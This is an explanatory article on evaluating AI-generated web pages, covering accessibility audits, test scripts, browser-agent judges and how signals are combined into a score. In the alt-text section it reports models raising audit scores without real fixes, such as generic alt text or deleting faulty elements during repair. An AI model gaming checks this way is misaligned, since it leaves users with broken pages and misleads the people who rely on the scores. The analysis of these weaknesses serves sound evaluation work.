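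Each audit either passes or fails, so one low-contrast label lowers the score as much as fifty do, and fixing 49 of the fifty doesn't change it. The score can also rise while the fault remains. If the model added a captioned video and a large, correctly marked-up table, each would bring in an audit of weight 10 that the page passes, and the score would rise to 118 ÷ 125, or 94.

The list of audits changes over time. Lighthouse 11 added 13 accessibility audits and adjusted the weights, according to Google, so scores from earlier versions are not comparable with later ones. The published table of weights also omits the audit for button and link size in Google's default configuration for version 13.3. A scorer that needs the weights should take them from the Lighthouse report instead.

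That configuration also lists ten manual checks, including whether the Tab key moves through the page in a logical order and whether keyboard focus ever gets stuck. These checks don't affect the score, although a failure can make a page unusable without a mouse.

### An unusable page that scored 100

In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović, in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, started with a simple, accessible page containing a heading, a link, some text, a list and a form. Matuzović then made it worse one group of users at a time:

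| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| mark the whole page as hidden from assistive technology | screen readers have nothing to read |
| remove the outline around the selected element and cancel every key press | the keyboard does nothing |
| hide the mouse pointer and switch off clicks | the mouse does nothing |
| in Windows' high-contrast mode, give the text the background colour | the text disappears for people who rely on that mode |
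| make the page 97% transparent | hardly anyone can read it |

The finished page scored 100 for accessibility.

By October 2021 Lighthouse had begun to detect two of these changes, but Matuzović got around both checks. Conffab's *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, the transcript of a later talk by Matuzović, gives the scores. Hiding the content from screen readers lowered the score to 95, because users could still reach some of the hidden elements with the keyboard. Making those elements unreachable by keyboard brought the score back to 100. The transparent page scored 94 because of poor contrast, until Matuzović used a different CSS property to produce the same transparency. A browser extension that uses more of axe-core's rules than Lighthouse does found only one fault on the finished page, the lack of a way to skip repeated content.

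Lighthouse has changed since then, and that page might score lower today. But none of the 13 audits added in version 11 tests whether a page works with a keyboard or a mouse, so a similar page could probably still get 100. A page with a perfect score has passed every scored audit that applied to it, but a person may still be unable to use it.

### What share of problems the tools find

Published estimates of the percentage of accessibility issues that audit tools find range from 20% to over 80%, mainly because they count different things. In *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, Roselli (2022) asked Twitter users what "issues" meant in such claims. Of 206 respondents, 43% chose WCAG success criteria and 38% chose the tool's own list of checks.

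The older estimates of 20% to 30% refer to the share of success criteria that a program can test. *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, published by Deque, the company that develops axe-core, counts individual faults instead. It uses data from first audits of more than 13,000 pages, which both axe-core and human experts checked. Axe-core found 57.38% of the 294,958 faults. It found faults under only 16 of the 50 criteria (32%), but those cover some of the most common kinds of fault.

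| Success criterion | Faults | Share found by axe-core |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 88,714 | 83% |
| Name, role and value of controls | 48,287 | 54% |
| Information and relationships | 36,382 | 45% |
| Parsing (malformed HTML) | 34,488 | 90% |
| Text alternatives | 23,701 | 68% |
| Focus order | 9,553 | 0% |
| Keyboard operation | 9,412 | 2% |
| Visible focus | 7,312 | 0% |

The average depends heavily on the mix of faults. Contrast faults make up 30% of the total, and without them the share that axe-core finds falls to 46%. For the three criteria on keyboard use at the bottom of the table, axe-core found 234 of 26,277 faults, or less than 1%.

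WCAG 2.2 dropped the parsing criterion. Roselli reports Steve Faulkner's claim that, without it, Deque's figure for the share of accessibility issues found by automated tests falls to 31%. Deque's own table doesn't support this. After subtracting the parsing issues, automated tests found 138,105 of the remaining 260,470, or 53%.

Deque has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, and the total omits any fault that both the tool and the experts missed. Deque's method was conservative in one respect, since it counted a fault in a shared header or footer only once. The figure of over 80% that Deque (2022) announced is for semi-automated testing, in which a person answers questions about the page, so it doesn't apply to a scorer that runs unattended.

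A scorer cannot use these averages to work out how many faults remain on a particular page. If axe-core finds six, it does not follow that there are about four more. A page with good colours and a broken keyboard interface could have dozens of faults even if axe-core reports none.

### Alt text that is present but wrong

Fathallah and colleagues divide accessibility violations into three categories. A syntactic violation is a missing or malformed piece of code, such as an image with no alt text. A layout violation is a visual barrier, such as poor contrast or a setting that prevents zooming. A semantic violation is code that is present but doesn't convey the right meaning. Their example is a photograph of a woman with the alt text "image". This passes axe-core's alt text test, which cannot check whether a description fits the picture.

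To find semantic violations, the researchers gave GPT-4o each page's HTML and a screenshot, and discarded any element it reported that was not in the HTML. On 16 pages, axe-core's rules found 97 syntactic and layout violations, and GPT-4o found 104 semantic ones. Axe-core found 48% of the combined total, but this is not a proper estimate of its coverage because nobody compiled a complete list of the violations on those pages. The researchers also found that some of the violations GPT-4o reported did not exist.

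A model can learn to raise its audit score without making a page more accessible. Alt text reading "image" earns the same credit as a careful description and takes less effort. Deleting the image also removes the fault. When Fathallah and colleagues tested three simpler ways of prompting models to repair violations, the models often deleted the faulty elements. In one case, a snippet went from sixteen elements to nine.

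### Human-written and model-written code

*Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour et al., 2025) compared human-written and model-written code for the websites of ten open-source projects, including Bootstrap and Django. One instance of a model summarised each block of interface code, and a second instance rewrote the block from the summary without seeing the original. The prompts did not mention accessibility. The researchers then measured the inaccessibility rate, which is the number of elements with an accessibility violation divided by the number that could have one.

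| Checker | Human code | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Equal Access Accessibility Checker | 0.425 | 0.347 | 0.348 |
| QualWeb | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.113 |

The models' averages are lower than people's, but most of GPT-4o's advantage comes from a few sites. With IBM's checker, GPT-4o did better than people on six projects and worse on four. Without Flutter and Foundation, the two projects where it gained most, the averages are 0.363 for GPT-4o and 0.380 for people. This is weak evidence that models generally write more accessible pages, and the models tested are now old. They were also rebuilding small pieces of an existing design, which is a different task from building a page from a short request.

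The types of fault differed more clearly. GPT-4o's code had 49% fewer contrast faults than human-written code and over 70% fewer alt text faults, but more faults involving ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that describe an element to assistive technology, for example by identifying a custom-built control as a menu.

Asking for accessible code did not help much. With IBM's checker, GPT-4o's rate, where lower is better, rose from 0.347 to 0.386 when the prompt asked for accessible code, and to 0.449 when the prompt also included examples of right and wrong code. The models tended to add accessibility attributes that conflicted with the existing code. A repair loop, in which one model reported specific violations and another fixed only those, lowered the rate to 0.292. The models worked from one checker's rules and the researchers scored the result with the other checker, which made it harder to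 improve the score by satisfying a single tool. With QualWeb as the scorer, however, GPT-4o's rate was slightly worse with the loop (0.112) than without any help (0.105).

### Ninety sites from current coding agents

Huq and colleagues studied complete websites built by much newer models. They used three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) and four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) to produce 30 versions each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The prompts described the features but did not ask for accessibility.

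A Playwright script then went through each site as a user would, for example by creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan. At set points it saved the state of the page, and axe-core, IBM's checker and QualWeb audited each saved state. This way the audits covered forms and views that appear only after a click. The researchers merged the three reports, so that an element flagged by several tools counted once, and calculated a score:

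score = 100 × (1 − (*VP* + *CB*) ÷ 2)

*VP*, the violation prevalence, is the share of elements with at least one violation. *CB*, the criterion breadth, is the share of tool-covered criteria that the site violates. If 80 of a site's 600 elements have violations and the site violates 4 of the 40 covered criteria, *VP* is 0.133, *CB* is 0.1, and the score is 88.3.

Averaging the two parts keeps a single repeated fault from dominating the score, but it also makes low scores very rare. If every element on a site had poor contrast and nothing else was wrong, *VP* would be 1 and *CB* only 0.025, so the site would still score 49. The formula also treats all violations alike, so a "Pay" button with no accessible name counts the same as a footnote with slightly low contrast.

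| Project | Mean score | Lowest to highest score | Faulty elements (mean) | Criteria violated (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 88.95 | 73.87–97.24 | 61.37 | 4.43 |
| Meal planner | 86.17 | 74.84–95.79 | 144.53 | 3.67 |
| Travel journal | 89.87 | 80.90–96.13 | 35.40 | 2.73 |
| All 90 sites | 88.33 | 73.87–97.24 | 80.43 | 3.61 |

Every site had accessibility violations, although 80 of the 90 passed every functional test. Websites built by people usually have violations too. Fathallah and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM that found detectable failures on 94.8% of a million popular pages.

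Contrast failed on all 90 sites and affected 62.71 elements per site on average, more than three quarters of all faulty elements. Many of these faults probably have a common cause, because one pale grey in a site's colour scheme can appear in every label, table header and button. A site with 60 faulty elements may need a change to one line of CSS. Other faults depended on what the site contained:

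- On 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels.
- On 25 of the 30 travel journals, the charts had faults such as missing names, so a screen reader could not present them properly.
- On the course catalogues, a common fault was a scrolling area that the keyboard could not reach.

The choice of model made a measurable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.20, Qwen 3.8 Max 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. The choice of agent and the amount of reasoning made no detectable difference. Each average covers only nine sites, and individual scores vary a lot by chance. The best and worst of three runs with the same agent, model and settings differed by 6.60 points on average.

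### Three blind testers

Huq and colleagues also asked three blind people to carry out tasks on one site from each project, taken from the group with the highest accessibility scores.

| Site | Faulty elements found by the tools | Problems reported by each tester |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2 and 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7 and 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2 and 3 |

The travel journal had the most faulty elements, but the testers reported the fewest problems there. The two counts can differ because pale text, the most common fault across the study, doesn't affect somebody who uses a screen reader, while one unlabelled field can stop them from completing a task. One tester also reported twice as many problems on the meal planner as another.

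The three sites show that having more faulty elements does not necessarily mean more problems for a blind user, but three sites are too few to estimate how strongly the two are related. The totals also can't be used to measure the tools' coverage, because they don't show how many of the problems testers reported were also found by the tools. The testers could not assess the barriers that pale text creates for people with low vision.

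### What accessibility instructions changed

Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with a Skill, a file of instructions that an agent can open when a task matches the file's description. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and another covered contrast and included three scripts for checking it.

| Measure (mean of 24 sites) | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
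| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with poor contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |

The general Skill raised the accessibility score by an average of 4.07 points over 24 pairs. With a standard error of about 1.3 points, this gain is unlikely to be chance. It is still smaller than the typical spread between identical runs, so a difference of this size on a single site would mean little. Scores rose by 7.18 points for the meal planners and 5.67 for the travel journals but fell by 0.65 for the course catalogues, and no site became free of violations.

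The same Skill lowered functional correctness by 19.01 points, a drop that accessibility scores alone would not have shown. The meal planners did worst, falling from 93.06% to 62.50%. The study doesn't establish the reason, but the agents did most of their extra work after the site was built, so late repairs may have broken features that already worked.

The contrast Skill achieved a similar accessibility score with a much smaller loss of function, 3.17 points. Agents with this Skill ran an accessibility check in 19 of 24 builds, compared with 11 of 24 for the general Skill. A ready-made script may be easier for an agent to act on than general advice. Both Skills raised token use, by 41% for the contrast Skill and 53% for the general one.

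Some repairs created new barriers. With the general Skill, agents often gave buttons longer hidden names for screen readers, but those names did not contain the visible text. People who control a computer by voice say the words they see, so a command may not work if the hidden name lacks those words.

The blind testers also tried versions of the three sites made with the general Skill. Across the nine pairings of tester and site, the number of reported problems fell in five, stayed the same in three and rose in one. The total fell from 38 to 32. This is consistent with the small gain in the score but is weak evidence for it, especially because the same people tested both versions.

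### The sample page

Axe-core reports the pale labels under `color-contrast`, with the measured ratio of 2.32 and the required 4.5. Lighthouse gives the page in the example above a score of 93. If the task text is the same grey, each task a script adds increases the number of failing elements, but the Lighthouse score stays at 93.

The audit misses the other three faults. The Delete button contains the word "Delete", so it passes the test for button names. A screen reader announces it as a normal button, but nothing happens when the user presses it. The Export button passes for the same reason. The photograph passes too if it has alt text, whatever its file size. Changing the label colour to `#767676` would raise the accessibility score to 100 but leave both buttons broken.

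## Operating the page with scripts and browser agents

Much of a page's JavaScript sits in event handlers, functions that run only when a visitor clicks, types or drags. A scorer that only loads and audits the page never runs them, so it misses every state they create, such as a list with three tasks or an error message under a form.

A page's appearance is a poor guide to whether it works. For WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues scored 6,273 generated applications separately on appearance and usability, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.36. Reading the source isn't enough to tell either, because a broken button on the first page can keep every visitor from reaching a feature whose code is complete.

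A scorer can test a page's behaviour with a script or a browser agent. A script performs fixed actions and compares the result with an expected value. An agent reads a description of what should happen and works out the clicks itself. Scripts take little compute and are repeatable, but whoever writes them has to know how the page is built. Agents can handle an unfamiliar page but make mistakes of their own.

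### Scripts that dictate the page

*FrontendBench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 148 requests with test scripts. Puppeteer opens the page and performs the actions, and Jest, a JavaScript testing library, checks the outcome. One task is to build a page of financial products with a menu for filtering them. Its script chooses "fund" in the element with the ID `category-select-id`, then checks that exactly two elements have the class `product-card`.

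A correct page that used the class `item` instead would fail. The prompts therefore prescribe IDs, classes and some visual details, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can follow a detailed specification. It is a weaker test of how the model would handle an open-ended request such as "make me a to-do list".

A task scores a point only if all its tests pass. In one example, a page for converting text to Base64 passed five of its seven tests. The model had used a browser function that cannot handle Chinese characters, so both tests with Chinese text failed and the task scored 0. The published example runs took roughly ten seconds or less and made no model calls.

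Human experts also scored the pages, and their verdicts matched the scripts' 90.54% of the time across four models. Zhu and colleagues reached this figure by repeatedly comparing the two sets of scores and correcting unclear prompts and faulty tests until agreement was high, so agreement on new tasks would probably be lower.

The remaining errors also favoured some models over others. According to the published table, the scripts passed 104 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pages and the experts passed 118. For DeepSeek-R1, the numbers were 111 and 100. The paper's text describes both models as doing better with the experts, which contradicts the table for DeepSeek-R1. The totals and agreement rates together imply that the scripts failed 16 Gemini pages that the experts accepted and passed 13 DeepSeek-R1 pages that the experts rejected. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second of four models by script and last by human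 judgement. Such differences may arise because the experts also judged whether the page looked right, which a script can only partly check.

### Scripts fitted to one site

Huq and colleagues used scripts without dictating any names. Their rules set out in advance what each site should do, and every version of a site used the same data files, so the correct results were known. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 then opened each finished site through Playwright, found the relevant fields and buttons, and wrote a script for that site alone, which could then run without a language model.

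To check the method, two software engineering students tested nine of the sites by hand. They agreed on 118 of 129 test cases, and a third reviewer settled the other 11. The automated verdicts matched the final human ones on 126 cases, or 97.7%.

Such high agreement is possible because the expected behaviour was fixed before anyone saw the sites, leaving little room for interpretation. Each script was also tailored to its site, so unusual labels or layouts did not cause failures.

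The figure is weaker evidence that the scripts catch faults, because an average of 97.83% of the test cases passed across all 90 sites. If the nine sites were typical, a checker that passed every case would have matched the human verdicts about as often. The result does show that the scripts rarely raised false alarms.

An agent that writes the script after the site exists might treat the site's bugs as correct behavior. For example, if a meal planner puts a recipe under the wrong day, the agent might write a test that expects the wrong day. Rules written in advance make this less likely, provided the agent follows them.

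### One agent-driven run, step by step

In WebGen-Bench, an agent receives a prewritten check, tries it in the browser and gives a verdict. Lei and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure for the newly generated sites in WebCompass:

1. Write the checklist. A language model turns the request into a list of tasks, each with the actions to perform, the expected outcome and a number of points. The list then stays fixed, so the agent cannot lower the standard after seeing the site.
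2. Operate the site. The coding agent Claude Code controls a headless browser through Chrome's developer tools. It clicks, types, scrolls and moves between pages, and saves copies of the DOM, console logs and screenshots as evidence.
3. Verify with code. For each item on the list, the agent writes a short JavaScript test, which might count the tasks in a list before and after a deletion. If the test fails, the agent reads the site's code, looks for the cause and tries again. It may change the selector, the expression that finds an element on the page, but not the behaviour that the test expects.
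4. Score. The agent gives each item a score and a reason. The procedure discards any score that has no screenshot, test result or log to support it.

The rule in step 3 allows the agent to accept a button labeled "New dish" instead of "Add recipe", but not a button that does nothing. Reading the code also helps the agent tell whether the test or the site is at fault.

All this is expensive. Model fees averaged $4.66 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.02 per task, but its scores agreed less well with human scores.

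### Why agents and code readers make opposite errors

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable single verdicts are. Its test set, WebDevJudge-Unit, has 502 cases, each with a page, a task and an expected result. People tried every task on the live page and found that 279 worked and 223 did not. Of the failures, 35.9% involved an element that did not work, like the Delete button on the sample page, and 30.9% involved a missing element. In about 12 cases the task itself was flawed. In one of these, the expected result of scrolling through a chat was that the user would be logged out.

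The agent UI-TARS-1.5 then operated the pages, while two language models read only the code. In this table, precision is the share of passed features that worked, and recall is the share of working features that passed. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Working features failed (of 279) | Broken features passed (of 223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
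| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 28 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 18 | 114 |

UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 each made 125 errors, so both were 75.1% accurate. But most of the UI-TARS-1.5 agent's errors were false alarms, while most of GPT-4.1's were missed faults.

A model that grades a feature by reading the source looks for code that appears to implement it. Working features normally have such code, so the model rarely marks them as broken. But broken features often have plausible code too, and the model cannot run it to check whether it works.

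The agent has to find the right control, use it correctly and recognise the result. A mistake at any step may lead it to report a working feature as broken. If it gets each step right 93% of the time, it completes a five-step task only about 70% of the time. It is less likely to make the opposite mistake and pass a dead button, because the button seldom produces the expected result.

Both kinds of evaluator can also be too literal. In another example from Li and colleagues, the page was required to have a row of stars for rating "Demonstration", but its row was labelled "Presentation". The instructions were to accept equivalent features. The human evaluator accepted the row, but the language model and the agent both rejected it.

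False alarms become a bigger problem as sites improve. Suppose that 95 of a site's 100 features work. At the error rates in the table, the agent would fail about 28 of the working features and catch four of the five broken ones, so seven of every eight reported faults would be false. The site would score about 68%. A site with only 80 working features would score about 60%, so a real difference of 15 points would show up as about 8. The ranking would still be right if the agent made errors at the same rate on every model's sites, but that is doubtful because a richer interface takes more steps to operate.

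Li and colleagues combined the two methods by counting an interactive feature as working if either the agent or a code reader passed it, which raised agreement with human preferences by just over one percentage point. This rule passes many working features that the agent failed, but it also passes a broken feature if just one of the two evaluators wrongly accepts it. When they disagree, it would be safer to have the agent try again or a person check the feature.

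One fault can also cause several checks to fail, so the number of failed checks can exceed the number of faults. In 15.2% of the failed cases, an earlier step had not worked. For example, nobody could select a quiz answer because the quiz had not loaded.

### When the agent also chooses the tests

The agents in WebDevJudge-Unit had a precise task and an expected result. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the original request and the finished application, so they had to write their own checklists and carry them out. The 100 applications came from Lovable, an AI service that builds websites. People had written a checklist for each application and recorded which items failed.

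Here precision and recall refer to defects, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. GPT-5.1 found 33.3% of the known defects, the most of any of the ten models, but only 25.8% of the defects it reported were real. No model reached 30% on the F1 score, which combines the two measures.

The agents missed many defects because they never tested for them. Their checklists covered 60% to 66% of the items in the human checklist. The checklists included most of the requested functions but only about half of the unstated rules, such as preventing two people from booking the same meeting room at the same time. When given the human checklist, GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the defects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 32.1% to 61.0%.

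Even with a good checklist, agents made many mistakes. Kong and colleagues found that agents often mistook a short rendering delay for a failure and tended to pass items without evidence either way. Longer sessions did not necessarily help. GPT-5.2 used about 70 turns and 7.4 million tokens per application, compared with 30 turns and 0.9 million tokens for GPT-5.1, but had a lower F1 score.

These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do much better. The gain from the human checklist is still a good reason to define the expected behaviour before testing starts.

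### Exploring first and scoring afterwards

A checklist limits what the agent looks at, so two newer benchmarks let it explore freely and leave the scoring until later. In *Cookie-Bench*, the evaluator first loads the page, takes a screenshot, collects any errors and gives a provisional score. An agent then plans a route through the page while the system records video, sound and a screenshot of each step. Final scoring starts only when the recording is complete, so that an early impression does not bias the rest of the evaluation. In one example, a copy of Super Mario got a provisional 8 out of 10 for functionality because all the expected parts were there. When the agent played it, the character could not jump far enough to cross the first gap, and the score fell to 7.

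An agent that explores freely may overlook a feature. Liu and colleagues point out that a failed check can mean either that the feature is missing or that the agent failed to find or use it. WebCraftBench reduces this uncertainty with code coverage, a measure of how much of the program has run. Before the test, a tool adds a counter to every JavaScript statement. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then explores the application for up to 100 steps, without access to the code or the scoring criteria. If three actions in a row run no new code, another language model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. Afterwards, a judging agent searches the record of the exploration and decides whether the application meets each criterion, citing evidence for every decision.

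On 360 applications, the suggestions raised median function coverage from 91.9% to 94.3%. The agent already reached most of the code without them, probably because the applications were fairly simple. The number of applications below 90% coverage fell from 139 to 99, but the number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. The researchers inspected applications below 70% and typically found faults that blocked the agent, such as a first page that immediately showed an error, so very low coverage is a useful warning of problems in the application itself.

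High coverage shows only that the code ran. A function that adds up a shopping bill incorrectly counts as covered after one use.

The complete WebCraftBench score, which also includes appearance, agreed with human preferences on 168 of 197 pairs of applications (85.3%). Agreement was 73.8% for the 65 pairs with the closest scores and 90.9% for the rest. In the only disagreement among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the human voter preferred a polished application that crashed during its main task to a plainer one that worked.

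### The sample page

This is the first step to find the dead Delete button. Assuming the list starts empty, a Playwright test could look like this:

```javascript
await page.getByRole("textbox").fill("Buy milk");
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Add" }).click();
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Delete" }).click();
await expect(page.getByText("Buy milk")).toHaveCount(0);
```

The last line checks that the task has disappeared. By default, Playwright repeats this check for up to five seconds, so a slow page still passes if it removes the task within that time. On the sample page, the task stays, so the test fails.

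This test would pass even if the model's repair made Delete remove the task from the DOM but not from the `tasks` list. The task could then come back the next time the page redrew the list. If adding a task redraws the list, adding a second task before the final check would expose this fault.

Clicking Export triggers the `taskList` error, which appears in the console log. Screenshots are little use here because a working Export might not change the page either. The scorer has to watch for a download and then open the file, because the `window.taskList` version raises no error but saves a useless file.

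In WebCraftBench, an agent could use code coverage to find the Export button, because the function behind it would show up as code that had not run. The Delete button has no code to run, so coverage would not reveal it, and the agent would have to notice the button and try it.

The pale labels and the large photograph don't affect any of these tests.

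## Combining the signals into one score

No single signal detects all four faults on the sample page, so a scorer that gives each page one number has to combine several. The result depends on whether a serious failure lowers the total or sets it to zero, whether the signals are combined as raw scores or first put on a common scale, and how much weight each one gets.

### Gates and sums

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results, so a high score on one signal can offset a low score on another. That is reasonable for a slow page with excellent contrast, but not for a page that fails to render. A gate prevents this offsetting by setting the total to zero when an essential check fails.

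Many scorers apply a pass/fail check before adding up the remaining scores. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026) describes the evaluator of Vision2Web, a benchmark based on real websites. A project that does not start within ten minutes gets zero for everything. For interactive sites that do start, the evaluator averages a visual score and a functional score with equal weight.

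*1D-Bench* (2026), in which models write React projects to match a design, instead multiplies the average visual similarity of the pages that rendered by the share of pages that rendered. If 80 of 100 pages render with an average similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is equivalent to a gate, because scoring the 20 failed pages as zero and averaging all 100 also gives 0.72.

In WebCompass, Lei and colleagues use a softer penalty, the harmonic mean, which low values reduce much more than they reduce an ordinary mean. Suppose a checklist has four items worth 10 points each, and a page gets full marks on three and zero on the fourth. The ordinary mean is 75%. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so the researchers replace the zero with 1 point out of 10, which gives 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 31%. As a side effect, this replacement can raise the score above the ordinary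 mean. If the failed item is worth only 2 points, 1 point is half marks, and the page gets 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 80%.

When a check is used as a gate, one wrong verdict can reduce a page's whole score to zero. In the WebDevJudge tests, the agent UI-TARS-1.5 wrongly failed 30% of working features. If it tested four working features on a page and its mistakes were independent, it would pass all four only 24% of the time, so a gate that required all four would give zero to about three out of four faultless pages. Gates therefore suit checks that rarely fail working code, such as whether the project builds.

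### Raw and standardised scores

A signal's influence on a sum of raw scores depends on its spread as well as its weight. If two signals have equal weight but one typically varies by 20 points between pages and the other by 2, the first almost entirely determines how the pages rank.

The usual remedy is the z-score, which measures how far a score lies from the average in units of the typical spread:

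*z* = (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *x* is the raw score, *μ* is the signal's mean and *σ* is its standard deviation. With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a raw score of 75 becomes 1.5.

In WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues report that the 17 models' average scores for appearance span 26.8 points, while those for meeting the functional, content and visual criteria span only 7 to 10 points each. MiniMax-M3 met the fewest criteria of all three kinds, but its pages looked about average. It ranks last with z-scores, whereas a raw average with the same weights would put it 15th, ahead of two models that met more of the criteria.

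The spread can also change even if the weights stay the same. When the researchers replaced the judge model, the range of appearance scores grew from 26.8 to 44.2 points, so appearance would have had even more influence on a raw average.

The drawback of z-scores is that they depend on which other models are included. Adding one very weak model shifts the mean and standard deviation of every signal. Because the standard deviations change by different amounts, this can reverse the ranking of two other models. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the means and standard deviations fixed in future versions.

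### Signals that barely vary or overlap

Some signals give nearly every page the same value, as Lighthouse performance often does for small pages. In a raw sum, such a signal mostly adds the same amount to every page's total. If every page gets 100 on two of four equally weighted signals, no page can score below 50, so the scores overstate the pages' quality.

Standardising creates the opposite problem. Suppose 99 pages score 100 for performance and one scores 90. The standard deviation is about 1, so the slower page gets a z-score of about −10. A difference that few visitors would notice outweighs any ordinary weakness elsewhere. If all the pages have the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. The scorer has to drop that signal or save it for a harder set of pages.

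Double counting happens when one fault lowers several signals. In WebCoderBench, a dead image link can lower the metrics for media quality, resource validity and console errors, and perhaps Lighthouse's best-practices score. A Delete button with no code behind it can lower only the metrics for which a judge model reads the source, so the dead image link can reduce the combined score more than the broken button does.

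Scorers can be designed to avoid some double counting. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting documents into HTML, publishes a separate score for table structure but leaves it out of the total because another metric already covers it. The judge's instructions in *Cookie-Bench* allow only one deduction for a problem that keeps logging errors.

### Where weights come from

The simplest choice is equal weights, as in WebCraftBench, where appearance, usability and meeting the criteria each count for a third. Equal weights still involve judgement, since somebody has to decide how many parts there are and what belongs in each.

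Other scorers set the weights by hand. *The Single-File Test* (2026), which compares the first pages that models produce, gives 40% to following the prompt, 35% to working correctly and 25% to the interface. Its author chose these weights so that the first two would count for more than the page's appearance. The reasoning is clear, but another author could defend 50%, 30% and 20% just as well. WebCoderBench tries to settle the choice of weights by asking people.

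### WebCoderBench

Liu and colleagues presented WebCoderBench at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They started from 5,000 requests sent to a company's online AI service in one week. Experts removed those that were incomprehensible, lacked necessary files or needed something other than a plain web page. Removing duplicates left 1,572 requests, of which 1,413 are text only, 123 include images and 36 include web addresses. Three language models drafted a checklist for each request, and people merged and corrected the drafts.

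The benchmark scores each page on 24 metrics in nine groups. Rules and standard tools produce 19 of the scores. Judge models produce the other five: one for code, one for appearance and the three for alignment (how well the page matches the request).

To set the weights, Liu and colleagues asked employees of the company to rank the nine groups by importance, then the metrics within each group. They used the Borda count to turn the rankings into numbers. The published weights fit a scale on which the first-place group earns 8 points, the second 7, and the last 0. A group's weight is its share of all the points. The two designers in the survey gave visual quality 15 of their 72 points, or 20.8%, so one of them ranked it first and the other second.

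| Group | Metrics | All 141 people | 23 developers | 2 designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | 1 | 13.8% | 14.7% | 16.7% |
| Content alignment | 1 | 12.5% | 14.9% | 9.7% |
| Content quality | 4 | 12.1% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Code quality | 5 | 12.0% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Performance | 1 | 11.5% | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| Accessibility | 3 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Visual alignment | 1 | 9.7% | 9.2% | 18.1% |
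| Maintainability | 2 | 9.6% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Visual quality | 6 | 9.0% | 8.6% | 20.8% |

Designers gave the two visual groups 38.9% of the weight, and developers gave them 17.8%. It is plausible that designers give visuals more weight, but two designers are far too few to represent a profession.

A metric's final weight is its share within the group times the group's weight, so metrics in small groups have an advantage. The paper publishes the models' z-scores before and after weighting, from which the weights of single metrics can be calculated. Console errors get about 2.0% and linting 1.5%, because they share their group with three other metrics. The proportion of comments in the code shares its group with only one other metric and gets about 5.3%. Performance is the only metric in its group and gets the group's full 11.5%.

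### Results for 12 models and two agents

The published totals are weighted z-scores in hundredths of a standard deviation, so a total of 13.81 is about 0.14 standard deviations above average. GPT-4o is from 2024 and the other models are from 2025. The two agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent, handled only 165 of the requests.

| Model or agent | Total | Performance | Accessibility | Maintainability | Functional alignment |
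|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-High | 13.81 | 1.27 | −2.05 | 0.88 | 5.51 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11.76 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.89 | 0.40 | −1.06 | 2.27 | 3.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 6.26 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| Manus | 5.24 | −0.56 | −1.00 | 1.58 | 3.29 |
| MiniMax Agent | 4.43 | −1.39 | −1.30 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.41 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 1.09 | −0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | −2.25 | 0.33 | −1.74 | 0.91 |
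| GPT-5-Codex-High | −0.03 | −2.14 | 1.78 | −7.52 | 2.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −2.31 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 1.51 | −1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | −3.73 | 1.17 | −1.05 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.88 | 0.82 | −1.18 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | −38.65 | −2.49 | −0.41 | −5.37 | −11.04 |

GPT-5-High came first overall but last on accessibility, and only GLM-4.5 was above average in all nine groups. Most of GPT-5-High's total came from the three alignment metrics. Another GPT-5 model judged those metrics, which may have raised GPT-5-High's scores, although the same judge ranked GPT-4o last.

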